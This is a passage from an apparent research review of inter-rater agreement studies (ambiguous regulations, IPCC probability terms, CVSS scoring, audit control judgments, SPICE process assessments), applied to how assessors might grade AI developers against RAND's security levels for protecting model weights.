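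The students had already taken a tutorial on six types of ambiguity. The two most relevant to RAND's text are vagueness, where a statement allows borderline cases, and incompleteness, where it gives too little detail. The other four were words with several meanings, unclear grammar, sentences that need more context and unclear references. For each paragraph, the students noted every ambiguity they found and its type. They also said whether software engineers should be able to build a system that complied with the paragraph.

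On average they found 33 ambiguities, and vagueness and incompleteness were the most common types. Their agreement was poor:

| Question | Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| How many ambiguities of each type does the paragraph contain? | Intraclass correlation | 0.316 |
| Is the paragraph ambiguous at all? | Fleiss' kappa | 0.045 |
| Should engineers be able to comply with it? | Fleiss' kappa | 0.005 |

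Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two people. The task in the last row is the closest to an assessor's job, and the students' agreement on it was indistinguishable from chance. They answered "no" in 83 of the 299 judgments that Massey and colleagues counted. Two people who said "no" at that rate without reading anything would agree about 60% of the time, and a kappa of 0.005 means that the students agreed hardly more often than that.

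One paragraph of the regulation requires systems to "Terminate an electronic session after a predetermined time of inactivity". Most students noticed that it doesn't specify how long, or whether "after" means immediately after. One student pointed out that "time" could mean a time of day, in which case the system should log people off at closing time. The researchers had examined the regulation many times but had missed several of the subtler ambiguities that students found.

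Background seemed to affect what people noticed. Policy analysts found more than four times as many words with several meanings as technologists did, while technologists found nearly twice as many cases of incompleteness. This is only suggestive, because the groups were so small that a few individuals could account for much of the difference. It could still matter for assessments of AI developers, since an assessment team may well include both engineers and compliance staff.

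These figures don't carry over directly to professional assessors. The participants were students working quickly on one regulation, and the researchers had asked them to look for ambiguity, which probably made them find more of it. People can also disagree about whether a sentence is ambiguous and still agree about what it requires. The question about compliance avoids that problem, but a requirement can be clear and still be impossible to meet. Two students judged a paragraph about permitting "only authorized users" to see health records to be unambiguous but impossible to implement, presumably because no system can guarantee it. The near-zero kappa therefore reflects disagreement about engineering as well as wording. An assessor grading RAND's "whenever feasible" also has to judge both what the phrase means and what is technically possible.

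### Putting a number on "likely"

Researchers can measure thresholds more directly when a word corresponds to a number. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, publishes numerical definitions of its probability words. "Likely" means a chance above 66%, "very likely" above 90%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understood the words that way.

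The researchers showed 223 volunteers, 60% of them students, 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant. One group saw only the sentences. A second could also open the panel's table of definitions at any time. The other two groups saw a numerical range beside the probability word in every sentence. One of these groups saw the panel's own ranges, and the other saw narrower ones.

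When the sentence gave no numbers, people interpreted the words very differently, and mostly as closer to 50% than the panel intended. A quarter of readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The separate table helped only a little. Excluding the phrase "more likely than not", the share of readers whose whole range fell within the panel's definition was 6% without the table and 14% with it.

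Printing numbers beside the words worked better. In the first two groups, 53% of best estimates fell outside the panel's definitions, compared with 41% in the last two. Individual readers also gave narrower ranges. For "likely", the typical gap between a reader's lowest and highest values was 23 percentage points, down from 30.

Surprisingly, 41% of estimates were still wrong when the answer was on the screen. Some of the sentences were confusing, such as one saying it was "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent", and readers may have mixed their own beliefs about the climate with the intended meaning. It is much easier for an assessor to compare a 25-day patching record with a printed 21-day limit, so numbers would probably help more with deadlines than they did with probabilities.

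*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarised a later study that found the same benefit beyond one American campus, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people again read the panel's statements as less extreme than intended, and ranges beside the words again brought their interpretations closer to the definitions. The ranges also made interpretations more alike across languages, which could matter if assessors in several countries graded developers against the same list.

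RAND's layout, which puts the figures in an appendix, resembles the less successful format. This evidence suggests that putting "21 days" in the same line as "frequent" should help more than defining "frequent" elsewhere. However, the evidence comes from how the general public reads probability words, and security professionals may read frequency words differently.

The choice of number matters as well as its position. Budescu described an attempt to set the boundaries from how American respondents ordinarily used the words. About 40% of Australian and British respondents' readings of the climate sentences fell within these boundaries, compared with 26% for the panel's official ones. People follow a definition more readily if it matches what they already mean by the word. If most assessors think of "frequent" as monthly, a monthly definition would produce more agreement than a weekly one,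 but it could also be less secure, because attackers may need only a week.

### What this means for "likely thwart"

RAND defines each level from SL1 to SL4 by the attackers that a system "can likely thwart." Only the bottom of a reader's range for "likely" matters here, since nobody would deny a system a level for stopping too many attacks. In the group that saw no definitions, 60 of the 65 readers put the bottom of their range below the climate panel's minimum of 66%. Assessors who read "likely" as these readers did would often accept a system that the panel's definition would exclude, and their minimums would differ from one another.

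Budescu and colleagues found that each person gave a word fairly similar numbers from one sentence to the next, but different people's numbers varied widely. Age, sex and attitudes to climate change didn't explain the differences. Some readers seem to be consistently stricter than others, which is easier to correct than erratic judgment.

Assigning a number to "likely" would settle only part of the definition. Budescu and colleagues warned that people may also disagree about the event itself, such as what counts as a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation. They advised defining the event as precisely as possible before attaching a probability to it. At SL4, the event is thwarting "most standard operations" by leading state-level institutions. Two assessors could both require a 70% chance of thwarting these operations and still disagree about which operations are standard.

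RAND did much the same when it asked experts to rate methods of attack. It gave them a written explanation of what the probability referred to, so that they would all answer the same question. The definitions of the security levels have no such explanation.

SL5's "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" is harder to fix. None of these experiments tested that phrase, and it may not correspond to any range of probabilities. Budescu and colleagues recommended building every term on one stem, such as "likely" and "very likely", so that the order is obvious. Even with the panel's terms, 64% of readers who saw no numbers in the sentences put at least some of the terms in the wrong order. Because RAND changes its phrase at the top level, readers may be unsure whether SL5 requires the same confidence against stronger attackers or less. If RAND meant less, a percentage would help, but if it meant that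 a reasonable person could defend the claim, a percentage would change the definition.

### When a different threshold changes a grade

None of these studies gives a rate at which assessors would disagree about a real developer. That depends on where the developer's practices lie in relation to the assessors' thresholds. Suppose assessors' limits for "frequent" updates to production servers are spread evenly between 14 and 35 days, and each assessor grades the measure met if the company is within their limit:

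| Company's actual update time | Assessors who would grade it met | Chance that two assessors disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 100% | 0% |
| 18 days | 81% | 31% |
| 25 days | 48% | 50% |
| 32 days | 14% | 24% |
| 40 days | 0% | 0% |

Every row has the same spread of thresholds, yet disagreement ranges from none to half of all pairs. A study of readers can estimate that spread, but only assessments of actual companies can show how many fall within it. Loose wording would cause little disagreement if most developers were either excellent or careless, but a lot if they aimed for the threshold and landed near it, as organisations tend to when they prepare for an audit.

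Evidence could also change the thresholds assessors apply. An assessor who learns that the slow servers have no connection to the weights may relax the threshold, while a colleague may not think the connection matters. The readers in these experiments couldn't ask the writers what they meant, but an assessor can ask the developer's engineers why an update took 25 days. The answer might settle the disagreement or start a new one.

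Massey and colleagues cited earlier research on a similar task, deciding whether software requirements met their legal obligations. People working alone tended to accept requirements that needed more work, while groups tended to reject requirements that were already adequate. Discussion may therefore reduce disagreement but also lead a team to agree on a stricter grade than most of its members would have given alone.

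## Experiments in which assessors judge the same written case

Researchers can get closer to a real assessment by asking many assessors to grade an organisation from the same written description. Any difference in their grades must then come from how they read the requirement, set the threshold, chose the grade or filled gaps in the description.

### Security controls at an invented company

In *Maturity level assessments of information security controls*, Schmitz, Schmid and colleagues (2021) report the experiment most like grading a developer against RAND's list. They wrote a case about a fictional cloud company, with an intended maturity level for each of ten controls from ISO/IEC 27002, an international catalogue of security measures. Practitioners graded each control from 0 to 5, and 56 of them gave usable answers.

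The median grade matched the intended level for seven of the ten controls. Individual practitioners were much less reliable, and their grades for many controls ranged from 0 to 5.

A median grade can be right even when many of the assessors are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose half of all assessors would grade a control correctly, a quarter would grade it too low and a quarter too high. A single assessor would be right 50% of the time, the median of three independent assessors 69%, the median of five 79%, and the median of 56 almost always. An AI developer normally hires one assessor or one team, so it should care more about the spread of individual grades than about the median.

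Taking the median doesn't remove an error that most assessors share, and the practitioners may have shared a misreading on the three controls where the median missed the intended level. Or the researchers may have been wrong. The intended level was their own judgment of what each passage of the case was worth, and a practitioner who disagreed might have had a good reason. The seven matches are some evidence against researcher error, because a badly written case would be unlikely to lead the typical practitioner to the intended level so often. The spread in grades doesn't depend on the researchers' answers, since 0 and 5 cannot both be correct for the same control.

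An experiment with RAND's measures would have more trouble here, because the researcher would first have to decide what a word like "frequent" requires.

### A severity scale with an official guide

Security staff use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) to rate how serious a software flaw is. They answer eight questions about the flaw, called metrics, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. The score falls into a low, medium, high or critical band. FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, publishes a specification, a user guide and 29 worked examples, so there is an official answer for many flaws.

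Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, recruited 196 people who used CVSS at work and had an average of 6.5 years' experience with it. Each participant scored four real flaws from short written descriptions. The researchers concentrated on three metrics. Attack Vector records how close an attacker has to get to the device, from anywhere on a network to physical contact. User Interaction records whether somebody other than the attacker has to do something, such as open a file. Scope records whether the damage spreads beyond the security boundary of the faulty component.

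| Metric | Flaw | Answer that follows from the guidance | Participants who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Malicious PDF opened in Google Chrome | Network | About 70% |
| Attack Vector | Malicious PDF opened in Adobe Acrobat | Local | About 60% |
| Attack Vector | Banking app that doesn't check servers' certificates | Network | About 60% |
| User Interaction | Web attack that needs the victim to click a link | Required | 76% |
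| User Interaction | Web attack hidden in a page that the victim visits | Required | 58% |
| Scope | Chrome, Acrobat and a database attack | Unchanged | About 60% |
| Scope | Both web attacks | Changed | About 40% |

Participants were least consistent on Scope. For each of the five flaws, roughly 60% answered "unchanged" and 40% "changed", whichever answer was right. At that split, two participants chosen at random would agree about 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from coin tosses. One participant said that if you ask ten people about Scope, "you get 10 coin tosses".

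The two PDF flaws show that an official rule can be hard to apply. Both involve a malicious image inside a document. Their answers differ under the guidance because Chrome itself fetches the document from the network, while Acrobat opens a file that another program has delivered. Participants who chose "network" for Acrobat argued that the PDF had come from the network. Wunder and colleagues pointed out that the relevant advice is spread over two documents.

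These answers can change the final rating. Under CVSS's formula, the Chrome flaw scores 8.8 (high) if Scope is unchanged, but 9.6 (critical) if an assessor answers "changed" and agrees with the official answers on everything else. For the banking app, nearly 30% of participants thought an attacker would have to be on an adjacent network. That answer alone lowers the score from 7.4 (high) to 6.8 (medium).

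The banking app also shows how a statistic can hide a disagreement that matters. The researchers measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which is 1 when everyone agrees and about 0 when the answers are as scattered as random picks. It was 0.75 for the banking app and only 0.33 for Chrome, although participants were at least as divided over the app. The coefficient treats "network" and "adjacent" as neighbouring points on a scale, so it counts the difference as small, much as a weighted kappa would. But choosing one over the other can change the severity band.

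The researchers chose these metrics and flaws because experienced CVSS users had said in preliminary studies that they caused arguments, so the results don't show how much users disagree about CVSS in general. The researchers excluded the other five metrics, partly because those depend on details of a system that wouldn't fit into a short description. Participants made 67 comments about missing context for the metrics on how much harm a flaw does, compared with nine for Scope. The study therefore leaves out the metrics for which assessors most lacked facts.

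Earlier experiments chose flaws at random. Wunder and colleagues report that in Holm and Afridi's 2015 survey of 384 people using an older version of CVSS, 38% of the ratings fell into a different severity band from the one in the US National Vulnerability Database. The database is an imperfect benchmark, since some of the 196 users complained that it doesn't strictly follow the CVSS guidelines. Allodi and colleagues (2020) left Scope out of their experiment because even the experts behind CVSS were debating how to identify its correct value.

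### Scoring the same flaw twice

Nine months after the main survey, 59 of the participants scored two of their original flaws again, mixed with two that were new to them. Their severity ratings often changed:

| Flaw | Same band | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web attack hidden in a page | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Server that reveals its software version | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| Malicious PDF in Acrobat | 15 | 6 | 6 |
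| Missing protection on a login cookie | 12 | 8 | 7 |

The study's headline figure is that 68% of these people changed at least one of their two severity ratings. Of the 118 individual ratings, 51 (43%) changed.

There were 27 moves up and 24 moves down, so participants hadn't become stricter or more lenient as a group. This looks like the erratic kind of disagreement, which can't be removed by adjusting for an assessor's strictness. Some of it may come from the brief descriptions, because a participant who has to guess how sensitive the exposed data is may guess differently nine months later. An employee who knows the product wouldn't have to guess. A change of band can also reflect a small change in score, since 6.9 is medium and 7.0 is high. But even small changes are a problem for a developer if its grade depends on when the same assessor reads the same file.

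Two of the four flaws are arguably not vulnerabilities. A missing cookie protection or a server that reveals its version number makes an attack easier but does no damage by itself, and CVSS assigns a severity of "none" where there is no damage. Fewer than one participant in ten gave that answer. One participant decided on a low score first and then got it by "arbitrarily selecting" physical access as the attack vector. An assessor convinced that a developer deserves SL3 could likewise choose between "partly met" and "met" to produce that result, and the grades would then be weak evidence about the individual measures.

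### Whether a published guide is enough

CVSS users had far more guidance than RAND gives, but they still disagreed, partly because many of them didn't read it. About 30% had never consulted the official documents, and another half had last looked at them months or years earlier. About a quarter used them while scoring, while 77% used an online calculator that shows a short explanation of each metric. In a quiz on details in the documents, 57% of participants wrongly thought the Availability metric covered access to data as well as the running of the service.

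Assessors who used the documents while scoring answered more of the survey's problem metrics correctly, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation after allowing for experience and other factors. People who did well on the quiz also scored flaws more accurately. Neither years of CVSS use nor self-rated knowledge of the documents made a detectable difference. This suggests that consulting the documents helps more than believing one already knows them, although people who consult them may simply be more careful. All the personal factors together explained only 12% of the variation in accuracy.

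The study found no benefit from official training either, but only 11 of the 196 participants had taken the course for the current version, so any benefit would have been hard to detect.

For Scope, the guide itself seems to have failed, because participants who had studied its explanation and examples still found the metric confusing. A guide can settle a question only if assessors read and understand it. Wunder and colleagues recommended gathering the advice on difficult cases in one place and improving what the calculator displays. The equivalent for a security assessment would be to print the threshold and the difficult cases on the grading form.

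### Auditors and the payroll questionnaire

Financial auditors have studied their own disagreements for much longer. Before they test a company's accounts, they judge its internal controls, the procedures that prevent or catch errors and fraud. This is close to what a security assessor does. In the 1970s, researchers found that they could conveniently study these judgments by giving different auditors the same written case.

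In *Experimental Study of Internal Control Judgments*, Ashton (1974) gave 63 auditors from four American firms a set of 32 descriptions of a payroll system. Each description consisted of answers to the same six yes-or-no questions, and only the answers varied. The auditors rated every system from 1, "extremely weak", to 6, "adequate to strong". They repeated the whole task on a later visit.

Haron's 1996 thesis *Internal and External Auditors*, which reviews this line of research, reports an average correlation of about 0.70 between two auditors' ratings and 0.81 between an auditor's own ratings on the two occasions. It also reports that auditors agreed with auditors at other firms as much as with those at their own.

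Some disagreement between auditors is to be expected, because each auditor's own ratings vary when repeated. A standard correction divides the correlation between auditors (0.70) by their consistency with themselves (0.81), which gives about 0.86. This estimates how well two auditors' settled opinions would correlate if momentary lapses were averaged out. By this estimate, a good part of the disagreement came from inconsistency within each auditor rather than differences of opinion between them. The estimate assumes that one auditor's lapses are unrelated to another's.

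However, like the "consistency" version of the intraclass correlation, these figures don't reflect constant differences in strictness between assessors. Ashton's 0.70 shows that auditors ranked the systems similarly, but it doesn't measure how often they would agree that a particular system was good enough.

Ashton and Brown (1980) later lengthened the questionnaire to eight questions and sent 31 auditors 128 cases, followed by 32 repeats. Haron reports that these auditors' consistency with themselves was about 0.10 higher than in the original study. The repeats came in the same packet, which may have made it easier for auditors to apply the same rule again. Ashton and Kramer (1980) gave the six-question task to 30 auditing students, who agreed with one another less than the professionals had.

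Reckers and Taylor (1979) found much less agreement. They thought six questions made the task too easy, so they used 36 from an audit firm's real questionnaire. Thirty auditors, with an average of seven and a half years' experience, rated five cases from 0% to 100%. The average correlation between auditors was 0.155.

It is tempting to read this as the true level of agreement, with 0.70 as an artefact of a simple questionnaire. But the choice of cases accounts for at least part of the fall. Ashton's systems varied widely in how many controls they had, while none of the five later cases was extreme, so the auditors had less to agree about. The size of this effect is easy to work out. If auditors are equally strict, the correlation between them is roughly

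r = V<sub>cases</sub> / (V<sub>cases</sub> + V<sub>auditors</sub>)

where V<sub>cases</sub> is the variance that comes from real differences between the cases and V<sub>auditors</sub> is the variance from the auditors' individual departures. A correlation of 0.70 means that the first is 2.3 times the second. Keep the auditors exactly as erratic as before, but choose cases that differ from one another a little over a quarter as much, and the correlation drops to 0.155. Each pair of auditors also had only five ratings to compare, so the individual correlations were very unstable.

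For the same reason, a trial with AI developers would show high agreement if its cases ranged from careless to excellent. A trial that concentrated on developers that had prepared carefully for SL3 would be more useful, because their verdicts are the ones in doubt.

### Why fixed facts produce agreement

The auditors in Ashton's experiment were given answers such as "Are these duties separated? Yes" and had only to decide how much each one mattered. Somebody else had already done most of the work, which includes deciding which employees to ask, which records to inspect, and whether one exception in a busy month still counts as separation.

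People can differ a lot about how much things matter and still produce similar ratings. Two of Ashton's six questions concerned separation of duties, which means that no single employee controls a whole transaction. On average they accounted for about half of the variation in an auditor's ratings. Suppose one auditor gives each of these questions three points and each of the other four questions one point, while a colleague gives all six questions one point. Both simply add up the points for every "yes". Because Ashton's cases balanced the answers against one another, the correlation between these two auditors depends only on their weights, a and b:

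r = Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²) = 10 / √(22 × 6) = 0.87

So two auditors with plainly different priorities would look nearly interchangeable across the whole set of cases but still disagree about particular ones. A payroll system that fails both questions on separation of duties and passes the rest gets 40% of the available points from one auditor and 67% from the other. Assessors could disagree in the same way about a developer that is strong on paperwork but weak on isolating its weights.

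Ashton's auditors seem to have roughly added up the six answers. Taken separately, the answers explained just over 80% of the variation in a typical auditor's ratings, while particular combinations of two answers explained only about 6%. This may be partly because the questionnaire lists each control separately, without showing how the controls interact. Real security often depends on combinations of controls, as with RAND's requirement for independent layers.

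The evidence that fixed facts cause the agreement is indirect, because none of these experiments gave one group of auditors a list of facts and another group the raw records behind it. Haron came fairly close by varying the format. She asked 64 external and 64 internal auditors in Britain to judge a payroll system with eight controls in three ways: from a yes-or-no questionnaire, by matching each control to the objectives it served, and by rating the risk that errors would get past each control. The two groups' ratings were closest with the questionnaire and furthest apart with the risk ratings. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant with any format, so the result only hints that fixed facts cause agreement.

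When auditors also have to weigh the evidence, they need to agree on what a grade means if evidence is missing. *Assessing Control Risk* (Morton and Felix, 1990) describes two audit clients whose risk of error would be rated at the maximum under then-new American guidance. The first client's auditor has found serious weaknesses. The second client's auditor believes the controls are strong but decides that testing them would cost too much, and the guidance doesn't permit a lower rating without tests. Anyone who saw only the two ratings would think the clients equally risky.

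Researchers gave 64 auditors from the largest accounting firms the details of an invented client and asked how likely its controls were to miss a serious error. They told 35 to rate the risk no lower than the evidence supported, and the other 29 to report what they believed regardless of the evidence. The instructions seemed to affect the ratings, but neither instruction clearly produced more agreement. The researchers also varied the strength of the controls and whether anyone tested them, which left only seven to nine auditors in each combination, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

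Security assessors also have to choose between grading on belief and grading on evidence. Suppose a developer's head of security explains convincingly that the company searches for intruders every month but can't produce any reports. An assessor who grades on belief would write "met", and one who grades on evidence would write "unmet". RAND's text gives no rule for choosing between them, and a clearer definition of "frequent" wouldn't provide one. Morton and Felix distinguished agreement on the final rating from agreement on the method, meaning what evidence to collect and how to weigh it. They suspected that when a procedure leaves the method unclear, the ratings will also be scattered, because the auditors are in effect performing different tasks.

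Auditors next decide what work to do, given the state of the controls. In *Expert Judgment in Audit Program Planning*, Joyce (1976) had auditors plan this work from the same case. The plan determines what evidence an auditor will later see, so two auditors who would give the same records the same grade may still differ in practice because they planned different tests.

### Who the assessors are

The audit experiments don't show a consistent relationship between experience and agreement. Joyce found that more experienced auditors agreed with one another slightly less. Hall, Yetton and Zimmer (1982) found the same weak effect with payroll systems, and also found that an auditor's dogmatism and tolerance of ambiguity affected the ratings. In Reckers and Taylor's study, the more experienced half agreed more, with an average correlation of 0.36 compared with 0.14 for the less experienced half,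 but Haron notes that Ashton tested the difference and found it was not statistically significant.

The evidence from security is no clearer. Allodi and colleagues found that accuracy on CVSS rose with years of work, but Wunder and colleagues found no such effect. This may be partly because "experience" covers many skills. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) gives the example of the Attack Vector metric, which requires understanding how the application uses the network. Someone who has spent years in compliance work may never have needed that understanding.

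Specialist knowledge may matter more than years of experience. *Preliminary control risk assessments by computer audit specialists and non-specialists* compared how the two groups judged the controls of a simple computerised system. Agreement was high within each group, but the groups differed significantly, and experienced non-specialists agreed less well than the specialists did. The non-specialists' employer also made a difference. RAND's list ranges from building security to cryptography, and few assessors will be specialists in all of it.

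Many audit researchers treated agreement as a stand-in for accuracy because nobody could say what the correct rating of a payroll system was. Haron cites 1985 research that found the two strongly related. Researchers also had a practical motive for valuing agreement. Morton and Felix noted that auditors who are sued often call experts to testify that they acted prudently, so a judgment that most colleagues share is easier to defend. But in the CVSS results for the two web attacks, about 60% of participants gave the wrong answer on Scope by the standard of CVSS's own worked examples, so a panel deciding by majority vote would have adopted the wrong answer.

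### What a written case leaves out

Assessors who judge a written case can't ask questions about it. The people who scored flaws for Wunder and colleagues had a paragraph about each one. At work they would usually know the product well, and most say they ask a co-worker when they are unsure. Interviews at a real company should therefore remove some of the disagreement that comes from guessing. But they can also create disagreement, if two assessors hear different answers or differ on whether to believe the same answer.

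Assessors reading a written case also do not have to find the facts themselves. If the text gives the company's update time, every assessor has the same number, and none can overlook a server missing from the inventory. Researchers have used written scenarios to ask assessors of US defence contractors about sampling decisions, but saying how many machines they would check is not the same as checking them.

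Most experiments also test people alone. At the participants' workplaces, an average of ten people take part in a CVSS assessment, and 55% of the participants said that colleagues always or often review their scores. Audit firms also review judgments. Individuals' judgments may therefore vary more than finished assessments do, if reviewers correct errors rather than defer to whoever wrote the first draft.

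The length of the task also matters. In a pilot for the CVSS study, 18 experts scored ten flaws at about four minutes each, and several said they felt depleted afterwards. The researchers cut the number of flaws to four for the main survey. RAND's list of measures for SL3 is far longer, and many of them take more than four minutes to assess, so an assessor may not apply the same threshold to the last measure as to the first.

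Finally, an invented company has no stake in its grade. A real developer chooses which documents to present, prepares its staff for interviews and may dispute a grade of "unmet". It may also pay the assessor and decide whether to hire them again. Two assessors who would grade a written case identically could respond differently to that pressure, with one keeping the "unmet" and the other changing it to "partly met".

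Some of these omissions increase disagreement and others reduce it, so adding a fixed allowance to the spread in a written case won't give the rate of disagreement for real visits. Researchers could still measure some of the effects separately, for example by giving one group of assessors a summary of a developer's patching and a second group the raw logs, asset lists and interview transcripts behind it. If the second group disagreed more, the extra disagreement would come from finding and interpreting the evidence, and better wording alone could not remove it.

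## Paired assessments of real organisations in software process trials

In the 1990s, the international project SPICE (Software Process Improvement and Capability dEtermination) drafted a standard for judging how well organisations develop software, which evolved into ISO/IEC 15504. The project also ran trials on working companies to test whether different assessors would rate them alike. El Emam and Goldenson (1998), in *SPICE*, wrote that one objective of the trials was to find out how repeatable the assessments were.

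The SPICE trials are a close precedent for grading AI developers against RAND's measures. SPICE assessors interviewed staff, read documents and compared what they found with written descriptions of good practice. Software buyers could use the results to decide who to give a contract. Two assessors could take different notes from the same interview, whereas people judging a written case all read the same text.

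The assessors in each trial still shared their evidence, so the trials don't show what happens when two teams choose their own. An earlier dispute suggests that the choice of evidence matters. *An Empirical Review of Software Process Assessments* (El Emam and Goldenson, 1999) recounts complaints that different teams reached inconsistent results when evaluating the same software contractor under an American scheme. Defenders of the scheme replied that the teams had often examined different parts of the organisation or interviewed different people. The assessors may therefore not have misjudged what they saw, but a customer relying on one team's result still couldn't assume that another team would have reached it.

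### How ratings become a capability level

SPICE divides software work into processes, such as designing software or managing changes to it. Assessors rate a "process instance", one process as carried out in one place, such as the design process on a particular project.

In the first version of the scheme, assessors rated individual practices as not, partially, largely or fully adequate. In the later draft, they rated broader attributes on the same four levels, with "achieved" replacing "adequate". Its wording was as loose as RAND's, because "partially" meant "some achievement" of the attribute and "largely" meant "significant achievement", with no threshold for what counted as significant.

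In the later draft, a fixed rule converts the ratings into a capability level. At level 1 a process achieves its purpose, at level 2 people also plan and track it, and at level 3 it follows a standard process defined for the organisation. There are two higher levels, but the draft's trial stopped at level 3.

| Level | Process performance | Two attributes for planning and control | Two attributes for a standard process |
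|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largely or fully | Not needed | Not needed |
| 2 | Fully | Largely or fully | Not needed |
| 3 | Fully | Fully | Largely or fully |

To reach a level, a process must be rated at least "largely" on the attributes that level introduces and "fully" on those from the levels below. A dispute between "largely" and "fully" can therefore determine whether a process reaches the next level. A dispute between "not" and "partially" never changes the level, because both ratings are too low to pass. RAND's benchmarks make no allowance for largely meeting a requirement, unless an assessor reads one into the word "roughly".

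### Fifteen processes at an aircraft company

In *Assessor Agreement in Rating SPICE Processes*, El Emam, Briand and Smith used a 1996 assessment at a British aircraft manufacturer. The assessed projects employed 50 people, who wrote software for the rigs that tested aircraft electronics before installation. Two assessors rated each of 21 process instances, covering 15 processes. One assessor in each pair was external, and the other worked for the company but not on the project being assessed. Three external and five internal assessors took part, and the internal ones had taken a five-day course the week before. Each pair questioned an employee together, but its members took separate notes and rated the practices before discussing them.

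The researchers wanted kappa, the measure of agreement corrected for chance, to be above 0.4 for each process. They chose that minimum partly from a scale used in other fields, which labels values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate". Nine processes passed. Four of these had perfect agreement, and the other five had kappas from 0.62 to 0.92. Six processes fell short:

| Process | Ratings compared | Agreement | Kappa | Consistently lower rater |
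|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implement software design | 19 | 57% | 0.33 | Neither |
| Integrate and test software | 18 | 94% | 0.65 | Not tested |
| Maintain system and software | 13 | 16% | −0.13 | Internal |
| Perform quality assurance | 54 | 52% | 0.28 | External |
| Perform peer reviews | 51 | 74% | 0.50 | Neither |
| Define the process | 18 | 50% | 0.37 | External |

Two of the six processes have kappas above 0.4 but failed because the researchers required statistical evidence that the true value exceeded 0.4, and these ratings were too few or too lopsided to provide it. The assessors of "integrate and test software" gave the same rating in all but one case, so it would be wrong to count that process as a failure of judgment.

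Across all 15 processes, the paired assessments agreed on about 79% of 376 ratings. Five processes accounted for more than four-fifths of the disagreements but only about two-fifths of the ratings. A pilot with RAND's measures might likewise find that a minority of them produce most of the disagreements, and those would be the ones to rewrite first.

In three of the six processes, one assessor consistently gave lower ratings than the other. For software maintenance, the internal assessor, a senior manager who was the company's chief systems designer, gave much lower ratings than the external assessor. For quality assurance and process definition, the same external assessor gave the lower ratings.

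El Emam and colleagues call these differences biases, but it isn't always clear who was biased, or whether anyone was. The internal assessor for quality assurance defended his higher ratings by saying he had inside information, some of which the interviewees hadn't mentioned. The researchers concluded that he seemed to favour his employer. He may also have been right about the facts, in which case the two assessors had different evidence. An AI developer's own security staff would have similar inside knowledge and an interest in the result.

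Neither assessor was consistently stricter on software implementation or peer reviews, so adjusting for strictness would not have improved agreement. The researchers suggested that the processes might be poorly defined, that the four grades might be confusing, or that the assessors might have gathered too little evidence. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. They also can't fully distinguish processes that are hard to rate consistently from pairs of assessors who tend to disagree, because most processes had only one pair.

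### The later draft standard

In *The Reliability of ISO/IEC PDTR 15504 Assessments*, Simon, El Emam and colleagues (1997) repeated the exercise with the later draft at Sanofi, a French pharmaceutical company. Two external assessors rated 40 process instances in two parts of the company's information systems operation. Weighted kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.86 across the five attributes and was 0.70 for the resulting capability levels. All six values were significantly above the 0.4 minimum.

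The weighting makes these results look better in comparison with the aircraft company's. A later paper on the same 40 process instances reports that the two assessors agreed exactly on an average of 71% of ratings, or three or four of the five attributes for a typical process. Most of their disagreements were presumably between neighbouring grades, which weighted kappa counts lightly.

Weighting had the same effect in the first trials. In *Interrater agreement in SPICE-based assessments*, El Emam, Goldenson and colleagues (1996) found at least moderate agreement between two teams in each of two assessments, and almost perfect agreement once they weighted disagreements by seriousness.

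Sanofi's assessors also added practices of their own where they considered the draft's guidance "too vague". For example, they broke down "deliver and install software" into seven checks, including identifying the customer's training needs and validating the installation. Their agreement was therefore partly due to these additions. Another pair might have added different checks and agreed just as well with each other, but not with the first pair.

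Assessors also had to adjust their expectations to the organisation. Simon and colleagues compare a software supplier with 2,000 users worldwide to a department serving 20 people in one building. The supplier may need a help desk with dedicated staff and formal service agreements, while the department may need only a project leader who logs requests and meets the users regularly. An assessor of AI developers would have to make the same adjustment between a start-up and a company with thousands of employees, and RAND's text offers only occasional guidance on how to do so.

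### A benchmark for kappa

By 1998 the trials had produced enough results for El Emam to work out typical levels of agreement. He combined four studies that used the first version of the scheme and calculated kappa for 70 process instances, from 19 projects in seven European organisations. A quarter of the values were at or below 0.44, half at or below 0.62, and a quarter above 0.78. He labelled the four groups, from lowest to highest, "poor", "moderate", "substantial" and "excellent". He advised assessors to aim for at least 0.63, and to consider changing their method if they scored below 0.45.

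These thresholds rank an assessment against others in the trials, so the best quarter would have been labelled "excellent" even if every assessment had been unreliable. They don't show whether 0.63 is good enough for any particular decision, and El Emam said there was no clear basis, such as an economic one, for setting a threshold that would.

He left out five of the 75 process instances in the four studies. For four of the five, the assessors had put every rating in the same category, which makes kappa impossible to calculate. The fifth was an outlier that he attributed to extreme bias by one assessor, apparently the senior manager at the aircraft company. Leaving out one value hardly changes the quartiles, but a customer who hires an assessor can't exclude a biased one afterwards.

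All the ratings came from individuals. El Emam assumed that teams would be more consistent, which would make his benchmark too lenient for them, but the trials didn't test that assumption. Individual ratings are still relevant to practice, since three of the 35 assessments in the first phase had only one assessor.

In their review of the trials, El Emam and Goldenson compared these quartiles with a scale used for medical diagnosis, on which a kappa below 0.40 is poor. They concluded that most process assessments had a respectable level of agreement. That seems reasonable for trained people rating single processes from shared evidence.

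### Whether fewer grades would help

Assessors may disagree because a scale has more grades than they can tell apart. Both research teams tested this by merging grades in the existing ratings and recalculating kappa. They made a three-grade scale by combining "partially" with "largely", and a two-grade scale by combining "fully" with "largely" and "partially" with "not".

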